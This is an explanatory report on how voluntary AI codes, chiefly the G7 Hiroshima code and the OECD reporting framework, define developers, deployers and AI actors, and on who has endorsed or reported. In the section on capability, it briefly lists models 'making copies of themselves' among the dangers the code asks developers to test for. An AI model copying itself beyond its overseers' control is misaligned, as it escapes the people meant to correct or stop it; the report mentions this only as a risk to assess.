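# Who counts as a developer or deployer under voluntary AI codes of conduct

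## What do "developer", "deployer" and "AI actor" mean?

A voluntary AI code of conduct is a published set of promises about how organisations will build, sell or use artificial intelligence (AI). No law obliges an organisation to accept one. International bodies, governments and companies have written such codes. The G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023, for example, concerns the makers of the most advanced systems. Whoever drafts a code has to decide whose promises it should contain, which is difficult because many organisations are involved in an AI product. One supplies computing power, another trains a model, another builds a product on the model, and yet another uses that product with the public. People in the field call this series the value chain. A promise to test a model before release is relevant to the laboratory that trained it but hardly applies to a city council that bought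 the finished product.

An organisation can endorse a code, sign it or report on its own practices. Endorsing a code means declaring support for the text as a whole, often in a public statement that makes few specific commitments. Signing goes further because the organisation puts its name to stated commitments, and outsiders can later compare its conduct with them. Reporting means publishing an account of what the organisation does. Some organisations do this by answering the questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for the Hiroshima code. A company may endorse a code and never report on it, or report without having signed anything.

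### Scope and eligibility

A text's scope is the set of organisations and activities whose conduct it addresses. Eligibility refers to the conditions an organisation must meet before it can endorse, sign or report. People easily confuse the two because they would expect a code for a given group to take its members from that group.

Voluntary AI codes often address actors that cannot formally sign up to them. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, calls on "all AI actors" to put its principles into practice "according to their respective roles". These actors include companies, public bodies and individuals, but only governments can adhere to the Recommendation. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021, also offers ethical guidance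 to AI actors in the public and private sectors, but the parties that agree to apply it "on a voluntary basis" are states.

Eligibility can also be wider than scope. The full title of the Hiroshima code names organisations "developing advanced AI systems", yet since May 2026 its reporting questionnaire has been open to organisations that only use them. Whether a code covers universities is therefore two questions, because its text may concern things universities do even if the body that runs it would not accept a university as a participant, and vice versa.

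### Four tests for choosing organisations

Drafters have roughly four ways to pick out the organisations they mean: by role, by type, by capability and by location.

An organisation's role is what it does with AI, such as training, adapting, selling, running or checking a model. One organisation can have several roles. For example, a company that sells a model and also uses it to sort its own job applications has two, and a promise it makes as a seller may not cover how it uses the model in hiring.

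Type means the kind of organisation, such as a company, university, charity or public body. A code can apply this test implicitly through its wording. For example, a code for "companies" leaves out a university that trains the same model. The European Union's AI Act, a binding law whose vocabulary matters for the EU's voluntary codes, is worded to avoid this. The main definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of that part of the Act, cover any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body".

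Capability is how powerful the AI is. The Hiroshima code relies on the word "advanced" and sets no numerical threshold. The EU AI Act has a category of "general-purpose AI model", meaning a model that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. The Act also has a higher class for models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models on record. Read literally, this standard changes over time, so a model could meet it one year and fall short the next without being modified.

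Drafters can define location by where the organisation is, where the system is put on the market or where the people affected are. The AI Act combines these approaches. According to *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, an unofficial copy of the Act's first chapter in its version of 27 July 2026, the Act covers a firm that places a system on the EU market, wherever the firm is based. It also covers an organisation in the EU that only uses a system, and it can cover one elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU.

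Most texts combine these tests, and a drafter can use one to set the code's scope and another to decide who may sign. For example, a code might address everyone who trains large models but accept signatures only from companies.

### How the definitions differ

"AI actor" is the broadest of the three terms. Under the OECD's definition, an AI actor is anyone with "an active role in the AI system lifecycle", such as a person or company that deploys or operates AI. The lifecycle, as the OECD describes it, runs from planning and design through data collection, model building, testing, release and monitoring to retirement. The OECD also uses a broader term, "stakeholders", which covers AI actors and everyone whom AI systems affect, directly or indirectly. If an AI system rejects someone's loan application, that person is a stakeholder, but the rejection alone does not make them an AI actor.

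UNESCO defines "AI actor" more broadly than the OECD does. Its definition covers anyone "involved in at least one stage of the AI system life cycle", and the involvement need not be active. UNESCO's life cycle is also longer, starting with research and including trade and financing, so a bank that lends money to an AI start-up could reasonably be called an AI actor. The bank might also qualify under the OECD's wording, but someone would have to argue that lending is an active role in one of the listed phases. UNESCO's examples of actors include universities and end-users, so its definition covers a clerk who types questions into a chatbot at work. The OECD's definition covers the clerk only if typing questions counts as operating AI.

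The two texts also differ in how they cover governments. UNESCO addresses its member states "both as AI actors and as authorities" that make the rules, explicitly acknowledging that states that regulate AI also buy and run it. The OECD's definition is wide enough to include a government department that operates a system, but it does not single governments out.

The AI Act centres on the "provider" and does not define "developer" or "AI actor". In outline, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and then supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free. A laboratory that trains a model but never supplies or uses it is a developer in the ordinary sense (an organisation that designs, trains or substantially modifies AI) but not a provider. A retailer that pays contractors to build a shopping assistant and sells it under its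 own brand is a provider, even if it employs no programmers.

The Act defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. It does not matter whether the deployer built the system. The definition explicitly includes public authorities, as does the European Commission's *Recital 13*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles. EU legislators did not change either definition when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of one term in Article 3, "safety component", and added two terms for smaller firms.

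"Deployer" is the term most likely to mislead, because outside EU law it often refers to a different party than it does within it. Engineers commonly say that a laboratory "deploys" a model when it releases it to customers. The OECD's list of lifecycle phases partly reflects this usage, since it pairs "deploy" with making a system available for use and lists operating and monitoring the system as a separate phase. Readers could therefore take a line such as "deployers should check for bias" to apply to either the vendor or the vendor's customer.

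Researchers have not agreed on what "deployer" means either. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 220 tools for responsible AI by intended user, adapting their list of roles from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their deployers are the people who validate a model beyond its training and test data, pilot it and fit it into existing systems, including auditors, impact assessors and system integrators. Under the AI Act, by contrast, when an auditor inspects a system for a client, the deployer is the client. Part of the difference is that the paper's list describes jobs within an organisation rather than organisations in a market.

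A finer division comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts. (In a Delphi study, participants answer the same questions over several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own.) The team needed a list of actors that all the experts would read in the same way. It drew on the same NIST framework and on an Australian government standard, then refined the result in discussion and pilot tests. Seven actors came out of this:

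- A general-purpose AI developer creates general-purpose foundation models, the large models on which others build.
- A specialised AI developer creates systems for particular applications or industries.
- An AI deployer puts AI systems into products or services, either for use inside an organisation (internal deployment) or for customers and the public (external deployment).
- An AI infrastructure provider supplies computing power, cloud services or data.
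- An AI governance actor writes or enforces laws, regulations, standards or guidelines.
- An AI user uses or relies on AI systems "without significant modification".
- An affected stakeholder feels the effects of AI decisions or outputs indirectly.

The split between two kinds of developer is the most useful part for reading codes of conduct, since a text about "advanced" AI may be meant to cover only the general-purpose kind. The deployer category is broader than the AI Act's because external deployment includes a firm that builds AI into a product and sells it. Under the Act, that firm will usually be a provider.

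### One tool, four organisations

Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it. A software firm adapts the model into a tool that screens applications for housing benefit and flags those that look ineligible. A city buys the tool and runs it. A university tests the tool for errors and bias and, in an unrelated project, releases a small model of its own for free. All four are in the EU. EU legislators had a similar case in mind in 2026 when they warned, in a recital of the amending regulation, that biased eligibility or risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences can shut some groups out of public services.

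| | OECD | UNESCO | EU AI Act | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | AI actor | AI actor | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | General-purpose developer |
| Software firm | AI actor | AI actor | Provider of an AI system, and "downstream provider" | Specialised developer and external deployer |
| City | AI actor | AI actor | Deployer, sometimes also provider | Deployer, and arguably user |
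| University, testing the tool | AI actor | AI actor | Unclear | No obvious category |
| University, releasing a model | AI actor | AI actor | Provider only on some readings | Developer of either kind |
| Benefit applicant | Stakeholder | Unclear | Affected person | Affected stakeholder |

The columns for the two recommendations are nearly uniform, which shows the weakness of "AI actor" as a tool for assigning duties. Under that term, the city and the laboratory both have responsibilities "according to their respective roles", but they have to work out for themselves which ones. The narrower vocabularies do divide the responsibilities, but at different points.

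The software firm has two labels in each of the last two columns. Under the AI Act, it is the provider of the screening tool, and because it built the tool on a model, it is also a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a provider that integrates an AI model into a system. If it retrained the laboratory's model, a separate EU rule on modified models determines whether it also becomes a provider of that model. In the Delphi study's terms, it is both a developer and a deployer, because it develops a specialised system and delivers it to a customer. Saeri and colleagues wanted categories that did not overlap, and the activities they describe mostly don't, but one organisation can carry out several of them.

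The city's role under the Act depends on how it acquired the tool. If it bought a finished product that carries the firm's name, it is only a deployer. If it commissioned the tool and runs it under its own name, it is also a provider, because it has had a system developed and put it into service. The Act counts a first supply "for own use" as putting into service. The city's role can therefore differ even when its staff run the same code on the same applicants.

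Who counts as the provider can also change after the sale. Under the AI Act, someone else can take over the provider's position, for instance by changing an ordinary system into a "high-risk" one, the Act's category for uses that could seriously harm safety or rights. This could apply if the firm had sold a general document-sorting tool and the city itself had turned it into a benefits screen. Under the version of the Act that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the firm would then no longer be the provider of that particular system. It would still have to cooperate with the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. It would not have this duty if it had clearly specified that customers were not to change the system into a high-risk one.

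The university's testing fits easily into the OECD and UNESCO recommendations but badly into the other vocabularies. The OECD's lifecycle has a testing and evaluation phase, and UNESCO's includes evaluation and validation. Kuehnert and colleagues would class the people who do the testing as deployers. The closest term in Article 3 of the AI Act is "conformity assessment body", meaning a body that carries out third-party checks of whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and an academic study of bias is not such a check. A literal reader might argue that a university which runs the tool on its own computers is "using an AI system under its authority" and is therefore a deployer. This seems odd, but the Act's exclusions for research do not clearly prevent it. Under the wording in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, one exclusion covers research and testing before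 a system reaches the market or enters service, but this tool is already in service. Another covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but the firm built this one to screen benefit claims.

People who use an AI tool's output or are subject to its decisions also have labels, though less detailed ones. UNESCO counts a caseworker who reads the tool's flags as an AI actor, because the caseworker is an end-user. The AI Act instead treats the city as the deployer, because the caseworker works under its authority. An applicant in the EU is an "affected person" under the Act. Saeri and colleagues make clear elsewhere that the Delphi study's category includes members of the public who are subject to AI decisions, although the study's word "indirectly" fits poorly for someone who has just lost a housing benefit.

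The texts differ most on the university's own small model. Because the university built and released the model, it is a developer in the ordinary sense and an AI actor under both recommendations. To be a provider under the AI Act, it must have supplied either an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, and a small model with a narrow purpose may be neither. Even if the model is general enough, the university must have placed it on the market, which the European Commission's text ties to supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A free release can meet this condition, since the definition covers supply without payment, but it is debatable whether a research group that posts a model online is engaged in commercial activity. The Act's exclusion for free and open-source releases does not settle the question, because it covers AI systems and does not mention models. A lawyer could reasonably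 advise the university that it is not a provider, even though it designed, trained and released the model.

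## Whom does the G7 Hiroshima code address, and who may endorse it?

The leaders of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union welcomed the G7's eight-page *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. Four short paragraphs at the start contain nearly everything in it about membership.

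The G7 Hiroshima code provides "voluntary guidance for actions by organizations developing the most advanced AI systems", according to its opening paragraph. The second paragraph calls for organisations to match their efforts to the risks. The third concerns organisations that "may endorse" the code, which "may include" bodies from four sectors (private, public, academic and civil society) "among others". The fourth calls for organisations to apply the code's eleven recommended "actions" to "all stages of the lifecycle", including deployment and use "when and as applicable".

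The code's third and fourth paragraphs seem to include a city council that runs a chatbot built on a leading model, the third because the council is a public body and the fourth because it uses advanced AI. The title and opening paragraph do not seem to include it, so whether the council may endorse the code depends on which passages take precedence.

### Role, type, capability and location

The G7 did not define "developing", the word the code uses to select organisations by role. A laboratory that trains a leading model from scratch clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the word covers a downstream modifier, an organisation that changes another's general-purpose model, for example by training it further. A firm that builds a product around someone else's unaltered model arguably qualifies too, since the code is about "systems" and the product is a system containing an advanced model.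 The position of a ministry that pays a contractor to train a model is also uncertain, because the code has no equivalent of the EU AI Act's rule on parties that have a system developed for them.

The code is clearest about the types of body it addresses. It names four sectors, and the words "among others" allow for bodies outside them, such as an international organisation. The only limit is the word "organizations", which excludes a person working alone.

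The code sets no numerical threshold for capability. It covers "the most advanced AI systems", including the leading foundation models and generative AI, and later shortens this to "advanced AI systems". The legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) call this a tentative definition in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, and suggest that the G7 avoided a rigid one so that the text could adapt as the technology changed. They add that it remains unclear which criteria should decide what is advanced, and list as possibilities the number of calculations, the size and quality of the data set, and the kinds of input and output a system handles.

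The code's list of dangers to test for gives an indirect clue to which systems it covers, but a reader cannot derive a cut-off from it. Only powerful models raise concerns about help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models "making copies of themselves". But the list also includes bias and breaches of privacy, which quite modest systems can cause.

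An organization can endorse the code wherever it is located. The code's stated aim is safe AI "worldwide", and it does not require an endorser to be headquartered in a G7 country or to sell anything there.

### Two readings of the endorsement sentence

On a narrow reading, the third paragraph settles only which types of organisation may endorse the code, and the title's condition that they develop advanced AI still applies. A university or government laboratory that meets this condition may then endorse on the same terms as a company. On an open reading, the paragraph drops the condition, so a patients' charity or city council that develops no AI may also endorse.

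The G7's wording favours the narrow reading. The title and opening paragraph establish which organisations the document concerns. Later paragraphs mostly use "organizations" without a qualifier, which a reader would naturally take to mean the same ones. Some passages also imply that the organisation has its own system. The action on marking AI-generated content covers content made with "an organization's advanced AI system". In the action on testing, organisations "commit to devote attention" to weapons and hacking risks when they design their tests, and a charity that develops no AI is unlikely to design such tests.

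The narrow reading does not easily explain the mention of "civil society", meaning charities, campaign groups and other non-profit bodies outside government. Training a leading model costs far more than most of them could pay. A non-profit research laboratory might qualify, so the words still have some effect, but it would be odd to list a whole sector on equal terms with the others for the sake of a few laboratories.

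The open reading takes the sentence at face value, because the sentence contains no condition about developing and the G7 could easily have added one. This reading also suits the ordinary meaning of "endorse", since a consumer group can endorse a safety standard for cars without making cars. But no wording in the code lifts the title's condition, so the open reading relies on the sentence not repeating it. If endorsing also means accepting the commitments, the charity would be promising to protect model files that it doesn't possess.

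The double "may" adds to the confusion. In "organizations that may endorse", it could grant permission or mean only that some organisations might choose to endorse, which would make the sentence closer to a prediction than a rule. The G7's *高度な AIシステムを開発する組織向けの広島プロセス国際行動規範*, the Japanese version of the code, is closer to the second reading. Its sentence translates roughly as "organisations that support this code can include" entities from the four sectors, with no separate word for permission. Japan chaired the G7 that year, so its version deserves some weight.

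The narrow reading therefore better explains who is supposed to carry out the actions. The open reading remains plausible if endorsement means only public support.

### What the eleven actions require

Another way to test the two readings is to see what an organisation that develops nothing could do under the code. The table shows who can perform each action. "Weights" are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

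| Action | Needs the developer | A deployer can do | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify and reduce risks | Test before release; keep records of data and design decisions | Test the system in its own setting | Serve as an outside tester |
| 2. Deal with weaknesses and misuse after release | Repair the model | Monitor for misuse; record incidents | Report a flaw |
| 3. Report capabilities and limits | Publish a report on each significant release | | |
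| 4. Share information on risks and incidents | Share evaluations of its models | Share incidents it has seen | Help to develop shared practices |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk policies | Cover training and release | Cover its own use; train staff | |
| 6. Invest in security | Protect unreleased weights | Assess its own cybersecurity | |
| 7. Make AI content identifiable | Build in watermarks or similar signals | Label content; tell people they are dealing with AI | |
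| 8. Prioritise safety research | Study its own models | Fund research | Conduct or fund research |
| 9. Direct AI at global problems | Choose which systems to develop | | Teach digital skills |
| 10. Advance technical standards | Apply them in development | Apply them in use | Help to write them |
| 11. Protect data and intellectual property | Manage training data | Protect personal data it handles | |

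Judged by their main instruction, six of the eleven actions need a developer (1, 3, 6, 7, 9 and 11). A deployer could carry out the core of three others (2, 4 and 5), and almost anyone could carry out actions 8 and 10. Some of these placements are debatable. A deployer that runs a model on its own servers holds a copy of the weights and could guard it, though this achieves little if the developer has already published them. The heading of action 4 describes sharing information "among organizations developing advanced AI systems", but deployers are often the first to see an incident.

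A university with no advanced model could therefore contribute under several of the actions, and action 8 might describe it better than it describes many companies. A charity could contribute to standards and teach people about AI. Neither could carry out the whole code, which counts against the open reading if endorsing means accepting all eleven actions. The G7 allowed some selection, since it asked organisations to follow the actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". That phrase lets an organisation match its effort to the risk, but it does not clearly excuse an organisation from actions it cannot perform.

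One sentence in action 2 appears to address deployers directly. Under it, organisations should "use" AI systems "as intended" and monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and a request to use a system as intended is normally made to a customer. But the phrase may be a drafting accident. In one October draft of the parent principles, the G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), the corresponding words are "as intended to monitor for vulnerabilities", which could mean that organisations should use AI as a monitoring tool.

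The word "deployers" appears only once in the code, in action 3, where they are readers of developers' reports. Developers are supposed to make these reports clear enough for deployers and users to interpret a system's output. Users can also report faults under action 2 and should be able to recognise AI-generated content under action 7. Academia and civil society are similarly included in action 4 as groups with which developers share information. This fits awkwardly with the code's third paragraph, which lists the same groups as possible endorsers.

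### How the wording developed in 2023

According to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima process at their summit on 19 May 2023, and the Commission announced its intention to work on a code at a meeting with the United States on 31 May. In July the White House obtained safety commitments from leading AI companies. A week later, US secretary of state Blinken and commerce secretary Raimondo wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that they would work through the Hiroshima process to "expand and internationalise these commitments". They added that this could inform "an international code of conduct for private actors and governments".

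In September, the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2023) promised principles for organisations "developing, deploying, and using advanced AI systems", and a separate code for developers based on them. They called the code one of the most urgent priorities because the technology was improving so fast. They listed ten possible principles for development, most of which became headings in the code with small changes. The eleventh heading, on data and intellectual property, came later.

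The G7 had advice available on how to define the parties more precisely. *Towards Responsible AI Deployment* (2023), from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, offered recommendations to the process that September. It urged governments to identify who was responsible at each stage of an AI system's life, and described eight kinds of stakeholder, while the code contains no comparable list. The paper separated those who develop a model from those who train it further, and organisational users from individual ones. It also noted that public institutions could be developers, providers or users.

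The four sectors first appear in October, in the draft that the G7 released for comment, *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. The sentence that lists them begins "Organizations may include, among others" and does not mention endorsement. The law firm Covington reported that the Commission's survey on the draft ran from 13 to 20 October and that G7 members intended to compile the code afterwards. According to Table.Media (2023), a German news service, governments agreed on the code during a visit to the United States by Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing.

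The G7 narrowed the capability test between the draft and the final texts. The draft covered "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI", which could include almost any chatbot. The final versions cover only "the most advanced" systems.

The G7 leaders published the finished principles, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, on the same day as the code. The Commission described the principles as the basis for the code, so comparing the two shows what the drafters changed.

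| Passage | Principles | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the guidance | Organisations "developing and using" the most advanced AI | Organisations "developing" it |
| The four sectors | Types of organisation | Types of organisation "that may endorse" |
| How far the text extends | To "all AI actors" | To "all stages of the lifecycle" |
| Risk policies (item 5) | "in particular for organizations developing advanced AI systems" | Phrase removed |

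Three of these changes restrict the code to developers. The drafters removed "using" from the opening paragraph. They replaced a reference to all actors with a reference to all stages, so the fourth paragraph's mention of deployment and use probably means that a developer should think about what happens to its system after release. They also removed the phrase in item 5 that singled out developers, which would have been redundant in a text meant only for them.

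The change to the sentence listing the four sectors is harder to interpret. If the drafters had kept "Organizations may include" after the new opening paragraph, the sentence would have meant developers of every type, which is how the narrow reading takes it. Instead they tied the list to endorsement, and this is the best evidence that they saw endorsers as a separate and possibly wider group. But they may simply have adapted an inherited sentence because leaders expected organisations to commit to the code.

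The drafts, the ministers' statements and the leaders' announcement give no reason for the sentence. The closest is Blinken and Raimondo's phrase "private actors and governments", but it predates the October draft by more than two months and leaves out universities and charities. The list may have been a stock phrase. In September the G7 ministers planned to consult "stakeholders in academia, civil society, government, and industry", and action 4 names the same groups as partners for sharing information. The drafters could have reused the phrase without considering whether a charity that develops nothing should be able to endorse the code.

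### The principles for all AI actors

On 1 December 2023, G7 ministers issued the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which covers organisations that use advanced AI. Most of it repeats the headings of the eleven October principles, which already applied to all AI actors "when and as applicable". The December version applies them "when and as relevant and appropriate, in appropriate forms", and adds "provision" to the list of activities. The G7 also acknowledged that "some elements are only possible to apply" to developers but did not identify them, so deployers have to work out which elements apply to them.

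The twelfth principle, which is new, asks AI actors to promote "trustworthy and responsible use of advanced AI systems" by improving their own digital literacy, training and awareness and, where appropriate, other people's. It gives disinformation as an example of a risk they should understand. It also encourages them to cooperate and share information about emerging risks and vulnerabilities. For the city council with the chatbot, this would mean training its staff and telling the supplier about faults. The code's action 9 already asked organisations to support public education about AI, so the main addition is that organisations should improve their own knowledge.

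In the ministers' covering statement, the G7 (2023) encourage actors throughout the AI lifecycle to "follow" the principles, but call on developers to "commit to the application" of the code. Under an attached policy framework, the principles apply in proportion to an actor's role and the system's risk, and people who use open-source advanced AI "are not exempt" from the relevant ones. Because deployers and users had separate guidance, the G7 had less need to bring them under the code, which again favours the narrow reading.

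### How others have interpreted the scope

Habuka and Socol de la Osa state the narrow view of scope most firmly, writing that the code "addresses developers of advanced AI systems only". They suggest that the G7 could later extend it to deployers and users, and they want discussion of how to divide responsibility and liability among the parties. Earlier in the article, though, they describe the code as one for organisations "developing and deploying" advanced AI. The narrower statement fits the code's title better, and they base their proposal to extend the code on it. It concerns whose conduct the code covers, so it doesn't settle who may endorse the code.

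They describe the code as building on eleven of the twelve principles and excluding the last, which is slightly inaccurate. The code's drafters did not remove the twelfth principle, because the G7 added it to the other text about a month after the code came out.

Japan's government applies the Hiroshima principles for all AI actors to more groups than the Hiroshima code. *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, classes business actors as developers, providers or business users, and public institutions can have any of these roles. The principles apply to all three groups when they deal with advanced AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' outline of the guidelines lists the code under developers alone. Japan led the process that produced both texts, so its practice is good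 evidence that the code's actions were meant for developers.

Early press and legal coverage was less consistent. Reuters called the document a code for "companies developing advanced artificial intelligence", which leaves out the other three sectors. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (2023) described guidance for "private sector and other organizations" that develop and use AI. The news service Agence Europe wrote of organisations "developing, deploying and using advanced AI systems". The European Commission had described the principles in nearly the same words on the same day, so Agence Europe probably conflated the code with the principles.

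### Endorsement without a procedure

The code has no procedure for endorsement. It names no office to receive endorsements and provides no standard wording, no check on whether an endorser qualifies and no way to withdraw. Officials also used different terms for what they wanted developers to do. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders called on developers to "commit to the application" of the code. On the same day, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked AI developers to "sign and implement" it, and the Commission promised that the names of the first signatories would follow soon.

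By December the G7 ministers were welcoming organisations that had "given statements to support" the code and hoping for "broad endorsement". They also planned a website listing organisations that "commit" to it. In January 2024, after Italy took over the presidency, an event in Rome launched a campaign for "adhesion", according to *The G7 Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, a notice from the IAI, the Italian research institute that organised the event.

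A statement of support could be quite informal. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* is a short post that also says the company had "signed up" to the White House commitments in July. Under the code as written, a university or a charity could post a similar welcome, and no official has the job of accepting or refusing it. In practice, this supports the open reading more strongly than the wording does, at least where endorsement involves only public support.

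In spring 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, judged the code's eleven items "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement without further specification". Its *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, which the Japanese government helped to fund, recommended turning them into tasks that outsiders could monitor. CSIS hoped that a substantial number of companies would then subscribe publicly. The G7 had meanwhile asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code. A questionnaire followed, and the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) presents findings from its pilot.

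## Who has reported under the Hiroshima code?

With its questionnaire, the OECD took on a role that the G7's code had not given to any office, which was to receive documents from organisations and publish them under their names. By the end of November 2026 it had published 60 reports from 44 organisations. These include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as a South Korean school, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees and RATP, the state-owned company that runs the Paris metro. The OECD's rules contained very little that would have kept the school out of a scheme built on a code for developers of advanced AI, and nobody seems to have ruled that it could take part.

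Different kinds of organisation have taken part since the pilot. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries tried a draft of the questionnaire between July and September 2024. They included developers, academic bodies, and firms specialising in AI compliance and auditing.

### The rules of version 1

The OECD launched version 1 of the reporting framework in February 2025, with 39 questions in seven sections. Its rules appear on the OECD's web page *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The page opens by inviting "organisations developing advanced AI systems", but the only eligibility condition it gives is that an organisation must be based in an approved kind of jurisdiction. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to the Hiroshima AI Process,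 lists three kinds: members of the OECD, members of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative that has partnered with the OECD) and jurisdictions that adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI.

The framework is narrower than the code, which has no location condition. A laboratory based outside all three groups may endorse the code but cannot report on it, however powerful its models are. A one-person consultancy based in one of them can report. The eligible area is still large and includes countries outside the OECD, such as India, from which Infosys reported.

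Participants had to answer every question, attest that their answers were accurate to the best of their knowledge, and complete the questionnaire again at least once every 12 months. The OECD could ask for extra information in between. Its permanent staff, the Secretariat, checked whether the organisation was based in an eligible jurisdiction, had answered every question and had given links that worked. They did not assess the substance of the answers, and their list of checks did not include whether the organisation developed advanced AI, or any AI at all.

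An organisation that committed to the code and completed the questionnaire was listed under the "HAIP Brand", a public display of names, logos and reports. This listing was the nearest equivalent to a formal endorsement of the code. However, Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), a law-firm summary of the launch, includes the OECD's caveat that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code.

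The OECD could remove an organisation from the brand page on any of four grounds:

- The organisation turned out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It had not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
- It missed the deadline for a request for extra information.
- It acted in a way "not in line with its submission", or its information was not accurate to the best of its knowledge.

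Only the last ground concerns an organisation's conduct, and under it the OECD judges the organisation against its own report, which may be less demanding than the code. The OECD therefore has no reason to delist a company that does little about security if the company's report says so. Because the Secretariat does not check the substance of reports, somebody else, perhaps a journalist or a former employee, must also notice a mismatch between report and conduct and persuade the OECD to act.

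Outsiders can check the annual rule more easily. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, nine had not reported again by 30 November 2026, more than a year after their reports came out. They are ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and a small American firm called West Lake. Their old reports are still on the OECD's list, but that doesn't prove they have kept the brand. The OECD may also no longer apply the rule, since it now only "invites" organisations to update their reports each year.

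### What happened to "advanced"

The code is for makers of "the most advanced AI systems", but the reporting framework's definition of such systems includes no test of capability. Bogen and colleagues write that the OECD defines advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer, from the inputs they receive, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This is nearly word for word how the OECD's Recommendation defines an AI system of any kind. The definition doesn't mention size, generality, training cost or danger, so it covers even a spam filter.

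The OECD's commentary broadly supports their account. Its *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* says that a "broad definition of advanced AI" allowed such different organisations to take part. The examples range from frontier model developers to small teams that build regional language models or connect a model to a store of documents. The small teams all work with language models, so the examples are narrower than the definition, but none of their systems would count as among "the most advanced". The questionnaire for version 2.0 does not define "advanced". One question refers to "AI systems" and the next to "advanced AI systems", with no evident difference.

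The capability test therefore does not affect who may report. It can still affect what participants report, because some read "advanced" in its everyday sense and left out AI products that the OECD's definition would have covered.

### Nineteen, 20, 24 or 25

Sources give four different totals for the first round, each correct at the time of counting. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced 19 organisations, although its list has 20 entries because Rakuten appears twice. TELUS Digital's report of 28 May 2025 brought the total to 20, the number covered by the OECD's main analysis of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published that September. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA reported in October and November, so Bogen and colleagues had 24 reports to study. Infosys brought the total to 25 on 29 December.

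The OECD's current pages describe the September analysis as covering all 25 reports, but the analysis's abstract gives the number as 20, and the last five reports did not yet exist at the time.

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that had promised in February 2025 to report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All 13 did, although Amazon took until the end of October. Seven of the first 19 reporters were not among those 13, and they account for most of the first round's variety. Two of the seven, the telecoms company TELUS and the Israeli model developer AI21, are the kind of large firms one would expect. The others include the school, the German consultancy and two more organisations with fewer than ten employees.

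### What Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology found

Bogen and colleagues work mostly at two research organisations in Washington, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They read the 24 reports, surveyed what they call the AI community, and interviewed designers of the framework, members of civil society and practitioners at major developers and deployers. The survey drew 110 responses. Respondents answered eight to 20 questions, most of them open-ended, depending on how well they knew the framework and whether their organisation had reported. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation.

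The survey is better evidence of opinions than of numbers. Roughly half the respondents knew of the framework but not its details, and people who answer a survey on AI reporting probably know more about it than most. The counts of the reports are more reliable because anyone can check them.

Of the 24 organisations, 18 were large (250 or more employees), three were medium-sized (50 to 249) and three were micro-enterprises (fewer than ten). None had ten to 49 employees, though many AI start-ups are probably that size. Nine were Japanese and seven American. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages.

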